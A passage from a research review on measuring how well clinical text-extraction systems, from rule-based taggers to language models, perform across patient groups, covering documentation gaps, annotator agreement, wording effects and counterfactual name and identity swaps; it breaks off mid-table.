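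Missing documentation lowers sensitivity, but it doesn't explain the system's low precision, because it can't make a system flag patients who report no problem. SODA flagged 44 patients for drug use, and none of them was among the 15 who reported it in the survey. Wang and colleagues suggest that the notes and the survey partly measured different things. For example, clinicians write down social and occasional drinking, while the survey covered a narrower kind of drinking.

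The survey isn't a perfect reference either. Only one of the 18 patients who reported abuse in the survey also reported it in the hospital's questionnaire. For education, 87 patients counted as disadvantaged in the survey and 269 in the hospital's questionnaire. Because the same patients answered both, the two questionnaires can't have measured the same thing.

The researchers also split the results by race, sex and age. Agreement between the system and the survey was broadly similar across groups. Two of the 27 comparisons (nine circumstances times three splits) showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual threshold. One of the two was for physical activity. The system found none of the Black patients who reported low activity, but it found only four patients of any race.

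This null result is weak evidence of equal performance. Agreement includes patients whom both sources mark as having no problem, so it can stay high even if the system misses nearly everyone who has one. The sample had about 94 Black patients, and very few of them would have reported the rarer circumstances. The researchers aimed for a sample that was 50% Black but got 22.7%. Black patients answered the survey less often, and those who did were less likely to have both notes and the hospital's questionnaire. Excluding people without usable notes may have removed those with the worst documentation.

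*Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* (Vest, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case that documentation is the main problem. The study surveyed 1,252 primary-care patients in Indianapolis, in English or Spanish, and ran a rule-based system over their notes from the previous year. Sensitivity ranged from 4% for financial strain to 13% for legal problems. But precision was 87% for food insecurity, 86% for unstable housing and 80% for transportation barriers, so when the system found one of these needs, the patient usually confirmed it. Vest and colleagues point out that a need appears in a note only if the patient volunteers it and the clinician chooses to write it down. High precision doesn't rule out extraction failures, though, because narrow rules can also miss facts that are in the notes.

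Vest and colleagues found that the system's AUC differed by age for financial strain, transportation and legal problems, and by race and ethnicity for housing and legal problems. For a yes-or-no flag, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Across all patients, it was between 0.51 and 0.56 for all five needs, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the groups may use health care differently, which would affect how many notes each patient has.

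### Why French notes looked nearly complete

In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite result. Their language model found at least one social fact in the notes of 95.8% of patients at Nantes University Hospital, close to the 98.5% for human annotators. Billing codes contained one for 2.8% of patients.

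The French figures are high largely because of how the researchers chose the notes. They used only notes with a social history section, which made up 32,666 of the 206,973 notes with predefined sections, or 16%. A patient also needed just one fact from 13 categories, including marital status, occupation and tobacco use, to be counted. The study shows that such notes contain far more than the codes do, but nobody asked the patients about their circumstances, so it can't show what share of them the notes contain.

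Notes also contained about 11% fewer social facts for patients born outside France, with an average of 4.87 for these 239 patients and 5.45 for the 1,397 born in France. The categories include ethnicity or country of birth, which French clinicians are more likely to record for patients who are not White, so the difference in the remaining facts may be larger than 11%. A model with equal recall in both groups would still extract about 11% fewer facts for patients born outside France.

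Bazoge and colleagues trained their model only on social history sections, and it made many false extractions when they ran it on whole notes. Limiting it to those sections avoids these errors but loses facts recorded elsewhere. In a test on 400 notes about patients with tuberculosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the nerves that control movement), the restriction would have lost 18.5% of all the social facts, mostly from notes without a social history section. If clinicians leave out that section more often for some groups, the restriction would make the model miss more of those groups' recorded facts, in addition to the facts their notes leave out.

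### How researchers measure agreement between annotators

Even for facts that are in the notes, the reference standard can be wrong. Researchers usually check it by having two people mark the same notes independently. The simplest measure is the share of notes on which they agree, but for rare facts this is high almost automatically. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned the same number of each label at random. If two annotators read 1,000 notes and each marks 13 as mentioning hunger, with only 3 notes in common, they agree on 980 notes, or 98%. Expected agreement is 0.013² + 0.987², or about 97.4%, so kappa is only 0.22. In *Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data*, two reviewers of notes about patients with diabetes had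 raw agreement of 0.98 to 1 on every type of social fact, but kappa ranged from 0.21 to 1.

To measure agreement on spans, researchers often treat one annotator as the reference and calculate the other's F1. The French annotators reached an F1 of 0.689 on their first 100 documents and 0.725 on the next 200, after refining their guidelines. Some of this disagreement is harmless. Amiri and colleagues point out that word-by-word comparison understates agreement, because one annotator may include a minor word that the other leaves out.

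Annotators agree less when the text is vague. Amiri and colleagues found much higher agreement on drug decisions than on treatment goals, which they attribute to standard terminology for drugs and more subjective or less specific language for goals. Goals were also rare, which by itself makes kappa less stable. Annotators who judged the emotional tone of 300 intensive-care notes for *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* had a kappa of 0.19, and the paper lists implicit wording and the annotators' different backgrounds among the possible reasons. In *Developing a Framework to Infer Opioid Use Disorder Severity From Clinical Notes*, agreement ranged from 20% to 100% across batches of notes and was lower for rarely marked facts and for facts about the patient's past.

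### How annotator errors create or hide a gap

Annotator errors matter most for stratified evaluation when they are more common in one group. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 documented facts, that the system finds 90 of group A's, and that it never extracts anything false. The annotators mark group A's notes perfectly but make mistakes on group B's:

| Annotators' mistake in group B | True recall in B | Measured recall in B | Measured precision in B |
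|---|---|---|---|
| Overlook 20 facts at random | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Overlook 20 of the 30 facts that the system also misses | 70% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Mark 20 extra passages that state no fact | 90% | 75% | 100% |

When annotators overlook facts at random, recall is unaffected, but the system's precision in group B appears lower because 18 of its correct extractions count as errors. When annotators add extra marks, they create a false 15-point gap in recall. When annotators and the system overlook the same facts, a true gap of 20 points appears to be only 2.5 points. This may be the most common of the three mistakes, since indirect wording is hard for both people and software.

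Little is known about how often any of this happens. Studies tend to report annotator agreement by type of fact or by batch of notes, and Amiri and colleagues don't report it by patient group. Annotators may agree less often where the names of drugs and conditions are scarce, and Elgaar and Amiri found simpler wording and fewer proper nouns in text about patients recorded as non-English-speaking. An annotator's own language can matter too. For *Machine Learning-Based Extraction of Breast Cancer Receptor Status*, annotators read pathology reports in Dutch and French, and some had to work in a language that was not their own. But two of the researchers later marked another 524 reports and reached F1 agreement of 0.92 to 0.96, so well-trained annotators can do such work reliably.

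The general problem is familiar in machine learning. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in test labels make comparisons between groups unreliable. If the labels are less accurate for one group, forcing a model to score equally across groups can increase inequality, according to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020).

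### Language models as judges

Because expert annotation is slow, researchers increasingly use a language model to grade another system's output. A judge given a human-made answer mainly has to decide whether the output matches it, but a judge given only grading criteria has to find the errors itself, and its mistakes become part of the reference standard.

Model judges often agree well with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found agreement between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract diagnoses and recommendations from model responses, and one clinician's check found at least 95% precision and 96% recall. However, clinical notes are messier than model responses. In one case from the review, a judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary medical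 concepts but 0.24 on altered ones, so good agreement on one set of material may not carry over to another.

These overall figures don't show that a judge is equally reliable for every patient group. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, six of them on information extraction. Thirty-six of the 49 studies did no bias testing, and only one tested for demographic bias. Thirteen involved no human experts.

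Li and colleagues are most concerned about judges that share training data and design with the systems they grade. If neither model recognizes an indirect description of hunger, for example, the judge won't count it as a miss. This can hide a gap between patient groups, just as it can when annotators overlook the same facts as the system. Judges may also favor their own output, which *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns can distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement with people is high. Using a judge from another model family reduces these risks, but it may still miss some of the same facts as the system. Comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts within each patient group would be a more direct check.

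### What the remedies cost

Patient surveys can reveal facts missing from the notes, but they are expensive and lose many participants. In the Florida study, payments alone came to about $25,000, or $60 for each of the 414 patients in the final comparison. Patients can report whether they have enough to eat, but they are less reliable on a detailed diagnosis or a drug dose. A survey also measures only the combined effect of documentation and extraction, so experts would have to annotate the same patients' notes to separate the two.

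Linking notes to other records avoids the cost of new interviews. However, researchers need permission to identify the patients, which the team studying geriatric syndromes could not get. Linked records also have gaps. Billing codes would have been useless for checking the French notes because the codes contained a social fact for fewer than 3% of patients. Keeping only patients who appear in every source can also change the mix of groups in the sample, as it did in Florida.

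Double annotation addresses errors in the reference standard but can't recover facts missing from the notes. It takes at least twice the reading time, plus time to train the annotators and settle disagreements. *Development of a Corpus Annotated With Mentions of Pain* used four training rounds, totaling 790 documents, to raise agreement between annotators (kappa) from 0.77 to 0.88. Because physicians' time was scarce, *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* had one clinician annotate each report and a second read only 10 of them. On those 10 reports, the two clinicians disagreed about the relevance of 24% of the questions.

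A small random sample for double annotation will contain few patients from smaller groups. The Boston dataset has 45 patients without English proficiency, so a random tenth of it would include only four or five of them. To compare annotator agreement between groups, researchers would have to oversample notes from the smaller groups, so they would need to know each patient's group before annotation starts.

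## How the wording of a note changes what a system finds

A system can miss a fact because of how the clinician worded it, even when the note states the fact and the annotators marked it correctly. Trained taggers, rule-based systems and prompted language models each have trouble with different kinds of wording.

### How a tagger learns common phrases

Elgaar and colleagues built a tagger for MedDec that first cuts a note into pieces of at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A pretrained language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. A final layer converts those numbers into a score for each decision category and for "none", and the highest score determines the token's label. The labels also record whether a token begins a span or continues one. For "Heart failure", the right labels are "begins a problem" and "continues a problem", and the software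 joins the two words into one span.

During training, the software compares the tagger's labels with the annotators' and adjusts the tagger to make the correct labels more likely. A common phrasing leads to thousands of adjustments, and a rare one to only a few. In MedDec, about 65% of the marked spans concern problems or drugs, and between 3% and 4% are advice. The tagger is therefore trained on many phrases like "furosemide 40 mg", where the drug name and the dose are both strong clues.

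"Should call the clinic if her ankles swell again" offers weaker clues, since words like "should" and "if" appear in every kind of text in the notes. It is also longer, so the tagger has more chances to make a mistake. If each label had an independent 95% chance of being right, the tagger would label every word correctly in 90% of two-word spans but only 63% of nine-word spans. Real errors aren't independent, but F1 in MedDec, averaged over three taggers, still fell from 17.7 on the shortest spans to 10.0 on the longest.

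The French model of Bazoge and colleagues had a similar weakness. Its F1 was above 0.80 for marital status and tobacco use, but lower for housing, income and education, which had few training examples or varied widely in wording.

### Recall by wording

Elgaar and Amiri measured how wording affects recall. They trained a RoBERTa tagger, a relative of BERT, on 350 MedDec summaries and tested it on 53 others. They sorted the test spans into bands on each of the seven measures of style that they also used to compare patient groups, and calculated recall within each band. The text of the paper gives the results for four of the measures, using exact matching (overall recall was 48%):

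| Measure | Easier spans | Recall | Harder spans | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of common words | up to 17% (4,114 spans) | 58% | 34% or more (1,113 spans) | 24% |
| Share of proper nouns | 34% or more (1,199 spans) | 61% | up to 13% (4,112 spans) | 43% |
| Hedging, such as "possibly" | absent (6,314 spans) | 48% | present (537 spans) | 37% |
| Negation, such as "denies" | absent (6,013 spans) | 49% | present (838 spans) | 40% |

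The share of common words, such as "the" and "if", made the largest difference, 34 percentage points. "Started furosemide 40 mg daily" would fall in the lowest band for common words, and advice to call the clinic would fall in the highest.

Wordy spans might be harder to find only because they tend to belong to harder categories of decision. To check this, Elgaar and Amiri used logistic regression, which estimates how each measure changes the odds of a match while holding the category and the other measures constant. The coefficient for the share of common words was −0.56 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.47), so the odds of a match are about 43% lower when a span's share of common words is one standard deviation higher. A 50% chance of a match would fall to about 36%. The effects of hedging, negation and proper nouns were no longer distinguishable from zero.

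Much of the effect comes from disagreements about where spans begin and end. When overlapping spans counted as matches, the difference between the lowest and highest bands of common words shrank from 34 points to 12. The tagger had found at least half the text in many of the wordy spans counted as misses. That may be enough to count how many patients received advice, but not to show patients the advice itself.

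The regression did not control for span length. Long spans tend to contain more connecting words, so length may explain part of the remaining effect. The list of common words also includes "no", "not" and "may", so "No diabetes" would score 50% and fall in the highest band even though it is terse. This overlap also makes it hard to separate the effects of negation and hedging from the effect of common words.

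Elgaar and Amiri report that narrative text, which is common in advice to patients, is consistently missed under exact matching. But the tagger found 47.8% of the advice decisions, almost exactly its overall recall. It did much worse on evaluations of test results (27.6%) and decisions about procedures (33.3%). The experiment is therefore better evidence of a problem with wordy spans in general than with advice.

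### From wording to patient groups

Elgaar and Amiri did not measure recall by patient group, which they propose as future work. Their results do allow a rough estimate of how much a difference in style could matter. If 10% of a group's spans moved from the lowest band of common words to the highest, the group's recall would fall by

0.10 × (58 − 24) = 3.4 percentage points.

With overlap matching, the same shift would lower recall by about 1.2 points. Both figures assume that the wording itself causes the misses, that recall within each band is the same for every group, and that the group's other spans stay as they are. They apply only to this tagger and to notes from one hospital.

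A shift of 10 percentage points would be large, because it would put 26% of the group's spans in the highest band, compared with only 16% of the test spans. The style differences between groups may be slight, so the real effect could be much smaller. Other factors could also outweigh it. For example, text about women is more narrative, which predicts lower recall, yet in MedExACT, a test of systems that extract medical decisions, systems scored higher on notes about women than on notes about men.

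Differences in the mix of decision categories could also create a recall gap between groups, but in MedDec it would be small. A group's recall can be predicted by multiplying each category's share of the group's decisions by the tagger's recall for that category and adding the results. The predicted recall differs by 0.3 points between men and women and by 0.1 points between patients with and without English proficiency. It is about 1 point lower for Black patients than for White patients, mainly because evaluations of test results make up 16.6% of Black patients' decisions and 12.6% of White patients'. This estimate assumes that the tagger finds each category equally well in every group.

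### Differences in disease

A group can also have lower recall because more of its members have a disease whose notes are hard to extract information from, even if clinicians write about everyone in the same style. In 2024 tests on the MedDec dataset, Elgaar and colleagues measured an F1 of 44.7 on notes about heart disease and 19.1 on notes about substance abuse. These scores are imprecise because MedDec contains only 23 notes about heart disease and 8 about substance abuse. Newer models may do better on both.

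Elgaar and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring diseases had less training data or were harder to learn. Heart disease has clear markers such as an abnormal electrocardiogram, while fibromyalgia involves widespread pain and fatigue, which are subjective and common in other conditions. The number of notes doesn't explain the pattern well, since depression had the most notes (32) and scored below average, while obesity, cancer and lung disease had 12 each and scored above average.

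The researchers also tested the tagger on each disease after removing notes about that disease from the training data. Performance dropped for most diseases, but not for substance abuse, depression, fibromyalgia or chronic neurological disease. The tagger had apparently learned little from the notes about these four diseases that it couldn't learn from the other notes, so adding a few more might not help much.

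Disease mix alone can create a gap in recall between groups. Suppose a system finds 70% of the facts about heart disease and 50% of the facts about substance abuse in both groups. If 90% of group A's facts concern heart disease and 10% concern substance abuse, the system's recall for group A is 68%. If the split in group B is 60% to 40%, its recall for group B is 62%. Comparing the groups one disease at a time would show no gap, but the extracted table would still be missing a larger share of group B's facts.

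### Words missing from the list

A rule-based system can only find wording that its rules cover. To compare rules with language models in Boston, Wang and colleagues built a word list for social circumstances from earlier studies and screening questionnaires, then added synonyms from a medical thesaurus and searched for phrases with similar meanings. The system still missed "Section 8", a US rent subsidy, and "WIC", a food program for women and young children. It also failed to recognize that a patient who "owns multiple homes" has secure housing.

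Across seven broad domains, such as housing and food, the rules had a precision of 96% but a recall of only 68%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, given five examples in the prompt, had recalls of 84% and 87%. Words missing from a list can also affect some groups more than others. Section 8 and WIC serve people with low incomes, so if a list leaves out those terms, the facts it misses will mostly be about poorer patients.

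The rules' true recall is probably lower than 68%, because Wang and colleagues used the same rules to select the test passages, which excluded any passage without matching wording. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence of how well the GPT models would find facts in passages that the rules miss entirely. The researchers also tried 500 unfiltered passages, but only 42 contained a relevant social fact.

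Vocabulary also differs between hospitals. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, built a dictionary of 12,234 terms for symptoms of COVID-19 and long COVID and refined it on notes from the Mayo Clinic. In a separate set of Mayo notes, the system missed 6 of the 1,067 mentions that an annotator had marked. Five other hospitals annotated ten notes each, and the dictionary covered 61% to 89% of the mentions in those notes, depending on the hospital.

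Of the 127 mentions the dictionary did not cover, 74 were new wordings for symptoms already in it, 39 were symptoms it lacked, and 14 were annotation errors. If two patient groups mostly use different hospitals, a dictionary refined at one hospital could therefore miss more symptoms in the other group's notes, even if neither hospital writes differently about different patients.

Rules sometimes do as well as language models. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, GPT-4 found the patient's age at diagnosis in every note that stated it, while the rules found it in 78%, but the two had similar results for disease behavior. The rules took about two and a half months to write and the prompt about a day, so updating a word list for each hospital or patient group could take a long time.

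### How prompted language models fail

A prompted language model doesn't depend on a fixed word list. The GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested recognized that "patient needs WIC" indicates food insecurity. Their errors more often came from misjudging how much evidence a label requires. One model, o4-mini, sometimes missed circumstances that a passage only implied and sometimes assigned a label on too little evidence. It also confused past circumstances with current ones and did not always follow the definitions in the prompt.

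The prompt affects whether false positives or missed findings are more common. Precision rose when Wang and colleagues told the models to require explicit evidence, and recall rose when they allowed them to make reasonable inferences. With a strict prompt, a model would probably miss more about patients whose clinicians hint at a problem without naming it.

Verb tense can also cause misses. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested five models on finding follow-up actions in discharge summaries. The models often missed a statement that the hospital had started a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for a clotting test. The statement describes a past event, but it implies that someone must keep testing the patient's blood.

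In the study by Dalmia and colleagues, the best BERT model scored higher than GPT-5.2 on F1 for sentences that contain an action (0.866 compared with 0.813) and on average F1 for identifying the type of action (0.668 compared with 0.570). Dalmia and colleagues conclude that current language models are better than trained BERT models at deciding whether a sentence contains an action, but they compare GPT-5.2's average over two classes (action or no action) with the BERT models' average over seven types of action. Some of the language models' apparent errors reflect labeling conventions that the BERT models could learn in training.

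Language models can also lose points by paraphrasing the note. A model might return "elevated blood pressure" where the note has "high blood pressure", which is correct but fails an exact match. Elgaar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on ten summaries. Its F1 was 3.8 with exact matching and 10.4 with looser matching, so paraphrasing explained only part of its low score.

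A model can also reach its output limit before it has listed every fact in the note. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, raising the limit improved the F1 of the further-trained language models by 0.052 to 0.085 and increased their recall. A low limit would mainly affect patients whose notes contain many facts.

Rewording the prompt can change a model's score by more than the size of many performance gaps. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) had small models write their own prompts for extracting facts from dental notes. The same model's F1 ranged from 0.534 to 0.657 depending on the prompt. A gap of a few points measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

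### Testing the same facts in different words

Rewriting a note while keeping its facts the same is the most direct way to test whether wording matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetiJev*, did this with synthetic notes about eye disease. The models had to grade each patient's condition using published criteria. The researchers trained one small model on notes in a single style and another on the same notes plus a paraphrase of each. They also tested a language model about 34 times as large and Jev 1.13, a commercial model that scores a fixed set of answers, without training either on the task. The table shows accuracy on new cases:

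| Model | Standard wording | Paraphrased by the same AI model | Paraphrased by a different AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained on one style | 99.6% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Small model, also trained on paraphrases | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Large language model | 87.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 92.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |

The small model, trained on one style, lost 21.5 points on the least familiar wording, while the large language model lost 3.9. Training on paraphrases removed most of the small model's loss, so its sensitivity came mainly from narrow training data rather than its size. However, grading a disease is a different task from extracting spans, and AI-written paraphrases may not reflect how clinicians' notes differ between patient groups.

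*Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024) compared BERT with Llama 2 7B after training both on real notes from three sources. Llama's F1 was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher on those sources and 4.8 points higher on a fourth source that neither model had trained on (84.6% against 79.8%). Llama seems to have handled unfamiliar notes better, although the fourth source may have differed in content as well as wording.

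Some changes to the text made almost no difference to language models' results. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026), researchers used software to cut 24% of the text from notes about liver transplants and 31% from notes about obstetric patients. Average F1 changed by less than 0.01 in both sets. Removing the same amount of text at random did more harm, so the software had mostly cut text that the model didn't need. If one group's notes are longer only because they contain more of this unneeded text, recall for that group may not suffer.

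*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) also reports that rephrasing the questions put to the models barely changed their accuracy, and that neither version was consistently better. The researchers did not vary the notes, so this is only indirect evidence about how differences in clinicians' writing affect accuracy.

Language models still have trouble with facts that require interpretation. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested a model on questions that hospitals answer for two heart-disease registries. Accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest type of question to 62% on the most ambiguous, although human reviewers agreed with each other 98% of the time. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* found that models performed well on diabetes, obesity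 and breathlessness, which clinicians usually state plainly, and worse on pain and family history. Both studies compare different facts instead of the same fact in different words, so they can't separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the question.

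## Tests that change only the patient's name or stated identity

Real notes about two patient groups differ in wording, illness and author at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a performance gap between the groups. A counterfactual test isolates one possible cause. Researchers take a note, change only the patient's name, pronouns or stated race, and run the system on both versions. Any difference in the output must then come from the changed words or from randomness in the system.

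### How the test works

In the invented note, a gender swap would turn "woman" into "man", "She" into "He" and "her ankles" into "his ankles". The patient still has heart failure, takes furosemide and lives alone, so the reference standard stays the same apart from the pronouns in the advice. Two scores summarize the results over many such pairs:

- Flip rate = pairs with different outputs / all pairs
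- Recall difference = recall on version A − recall on version B

Suppose there are 100 pairs, each containing one fact. The system finds the fact in both versions of 80 pairs, only in version A of 6, only in version B of 6, and in neither version of 8. The flip rate is 12%, but recall is 86% for both versions, so the recall difference is zero. If all 12 flips had been misses in version B, recall would be 92% for A and 80% for B. The flip rate therefore measures how often changing the identity words changes the result, and the recall difference shows whether the system misses more facts for one group. Neither score measures quality, since a system that never finds anything scores zero on both.

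Language models can also give different answers to the same text on two runs, so a test needs a control. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients, includes a possible control that replaces a name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If that swap changes 5% of outputs and a gender swap changes 6%, most of the changes in the gender swap have little to do with gender.

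The method also works for a patient's language. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time to a case, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", without changing the symptoms or vital signs. An extraction test could do the same with notes. However, a system might correctly extract the need for an interpreter as a new fact, so the flip rate should count only changes to the other facts.

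### Unequal removal of names

Hospitals usually have to remove names and other identifiers from notes before sharing them with researchers. Software that does this is a kind of extraction system that marks each span naming a person, then deletes or replaces it. Recall is especially important because a missed name can reveal who the patient is.

Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, built 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names. The sets varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the first names were popular. The researchers took the popularity of first names from US Social Security data and linked the names to racial groups using mortgage applications, where applicants had stated their race. The most popular American names were all associated with White people, so the comparison by race used only names of medium popularity.

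The researchers marked every name in 100 real discharge summaries. They then made ten copies of each summary for each set of names, replacing the marked names with random ones from that set. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions. They ran nine systems on these notes: three general language-processing libraries (spaCy, Stanza and flair), three commercial services, and three free tools for removing identifiers (NeuroNER, Philter and MIST). They later added GPT-4.

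To compare groups, they calculated how far each group's recall was from the recall for all the groups together, and averaged the results:

average deviation = (1/k) × Σ |recall in group i − recall in all groups|

Here k is the number of groups. The table gives the deviations in percentage points:

| System | Recall | Precision | Deviation by race | Deviation by popularity | Deviation by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
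| spaCy | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 67.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| flair | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 66.4% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | 86.9% | 60.9% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 94.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 22.7% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 47.4% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
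| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These averages understate the gaps between groups. NeuroNER's deviation by race was 4.5 points, but its recall for Asian names was 8.9 points below the average of the four racial groups, or about 12 points below the average of the other three. With two groups of equal size, the deviation is half the gap, so MIST's deviation of 1.3 points by gender means a gap of about 2.6 points. All nine original systems found female names at least as often as male names. The three commercial services did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian names.

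The de-identification software Philter had no racial gap, but less than a quarter of what it removed was a name. Removing so much other text could also delete facts that a later extraction system needs.

Average recall across the nine systems was higher for rare White names than for Asian names of medium popularity. Xiao and colleagues emphasize this comparison, but they measured popularity separately for each gender, so their rare names for women include Glenn, Lyle and Heath. These are familiar men's names, which may have made them easier to recognize.

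The hardest names to find usually had another meaning in English, such as "An", an Asian first name that is also an article, and "Cleveland", a first name that is also a city. The researchers reran the test using only ambiguous first names for White, Black and Asian people to see whether ambiguity explained the racial gaps. For most systems, the three groups ranked in the same order by recall as before, so ambiguity lowers recall but probably doesn't account for the differences by race.

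Xiao and colleagues then trained spaCy and NeuroNER further on clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets, and tested them on other names from the same sets. Recall rose from 62% to 95% for spaCy and from 95% to 98% for NeuroNER. NeuroNER's deviation by race fell from 4.4 points to 1.9, but spaCy's hardly changed, from 2.7 to 2.4. But when the training notes contained only popular names, the deviation by race grew to 9.4 points for spaCy and 6.5 for NeuroNER, and NeuroNER's recall dropped to 87%.

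### Newer tests of name removal

The figures for individual products are out of date, since they describe software from 2023 or earlier, but newer taggers can have the same weakness. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on Boston discharge summaries filled with invented American names, addresses and phone numbers. They then filled other English-language summaries with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers.

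BERT's recall was 99% on American identifiers but 75% on Bengali ones and 83% on French ones, with the other three in between. For some groups, the drop was larger on names alone, and BERT found nearly all British names but only about half of the Bengali ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model given only a prompt, found at least 95% of identifiers in every language. However, 19% to 38% of the words it removed were not identifiers.

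More varied training data also fixed most of this problem. After training on several kinds of identifiers, BERT's recall was at least 98% for each of the five languages, even when the researchers had left that language out of the training data. All the identifiers came from fixed lists in one software library, so real names may be harder to detect.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that performance did not differ by the gender of the name. Most of their results support this, but the three Qwen models they tested found French men's names 5 to 6 points more often than French women's names.

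Large language models can miss names too. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on real names that are one letter away from a word that isn't a personal name, such as "Albanir" and "Albania". Recall was 20% to 40% lower than for popular American first names in the same short texts. The researchers had GPT-4o write the texts so that the name could refer to either a person or a thing, whereas a clinical note usually gives more clues about which is meant. That may be why GPT-4 had little trouble with ambiguous names in the discharge summaries. Pham and colleagues grouped names by the words they resemble, so their results show a risk for people with uncommon names but don't measure a gap by race.

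### Race and gender words in sentences about social circumstances

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, applied the counterfactual test to a more typical extraction task. They trained Flan-T5, an openly available language model, on notes about cancer patients in Boston. The model labeled sentences about employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationships or social support. One version labeled any mention of these subjects, and another labeled only adverse circumstances such as unemployment.

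The researchers could not send real patient notes to ChatGPT, so they had GPT-3.5 write sentences for the test. GPT-4 then added a race or ethnicity and a gender to each sentence. "Widower", for example, became "Hispanic widower". People checked the sentences, and the researchers counted how often a model gave different labels to the versions with and without the added words:

| Task | Sentence pairs | Flip rate, trained Flan-T5 | Flip rate, ChatGPT |
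|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 419 | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse circumstances only | 253 | 9.9% | 18.2% |

ChatGPT's flip rate was significantly higher than the other model's on both tasks. When looking for any mention, ChatGPT also changed its labels significantly more often when female words were added than when male words were. No other difference between groups was significant for either model. Hispanic descriptors caused the most flips on the first task and Black descriptors on the second, but with so few sentences this could be chance.

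These flip rates probably overstate the effect of identity. GPT-4's instructions included an example that changed "Owner operator food truck" to "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck", which adds an identity but also makes the clipped phrase more fluent. The researchers did not test neutral additions, so we can't tell how often adding a word like "tall" to "widower" would have changed the label. ChatGPT was least stable on social support, changing its label for 27 of 48 sentences. Guevara and colleagues describe the wording of such sentences as highly variable, and a label assigned with low confidence may change after almost any edit.

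The flip rate also counts a change from a wrong label to a right one. The test therefore shows that the added words, or the small edits that came with them, affected the labels, but it doesn't show that either model would miss more facts about Black or Hispanic patients. The GPT models in the study date from 2023, so current models may have different flip rates.

### Gender-swapped care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used real records about older people receiving care from a London local authority. The models wrote summaries, a task similar to extraction because it also requires selecting facts from a note. Anyone who reads only the summary will miss the facts it leaves out.

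The study uses a definition called counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person if its output would be the same had the person belonged to another group and everything else stayed the same:

P(Ŷ with A = a | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A = a′ | A = a, X = x)

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the person's actual group, a′ is the other group and X is everything else about the person. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible output.

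Rickman used Llama 3 to write a male and a female version of each record, then discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Rickman then counted words from four lists in the summaries. The table shows the results for the two newer models, both from 2024:

| Type of word | Gemma, female version | Gemma, male version | Llama 3, female version | Llama 3, male version |
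|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

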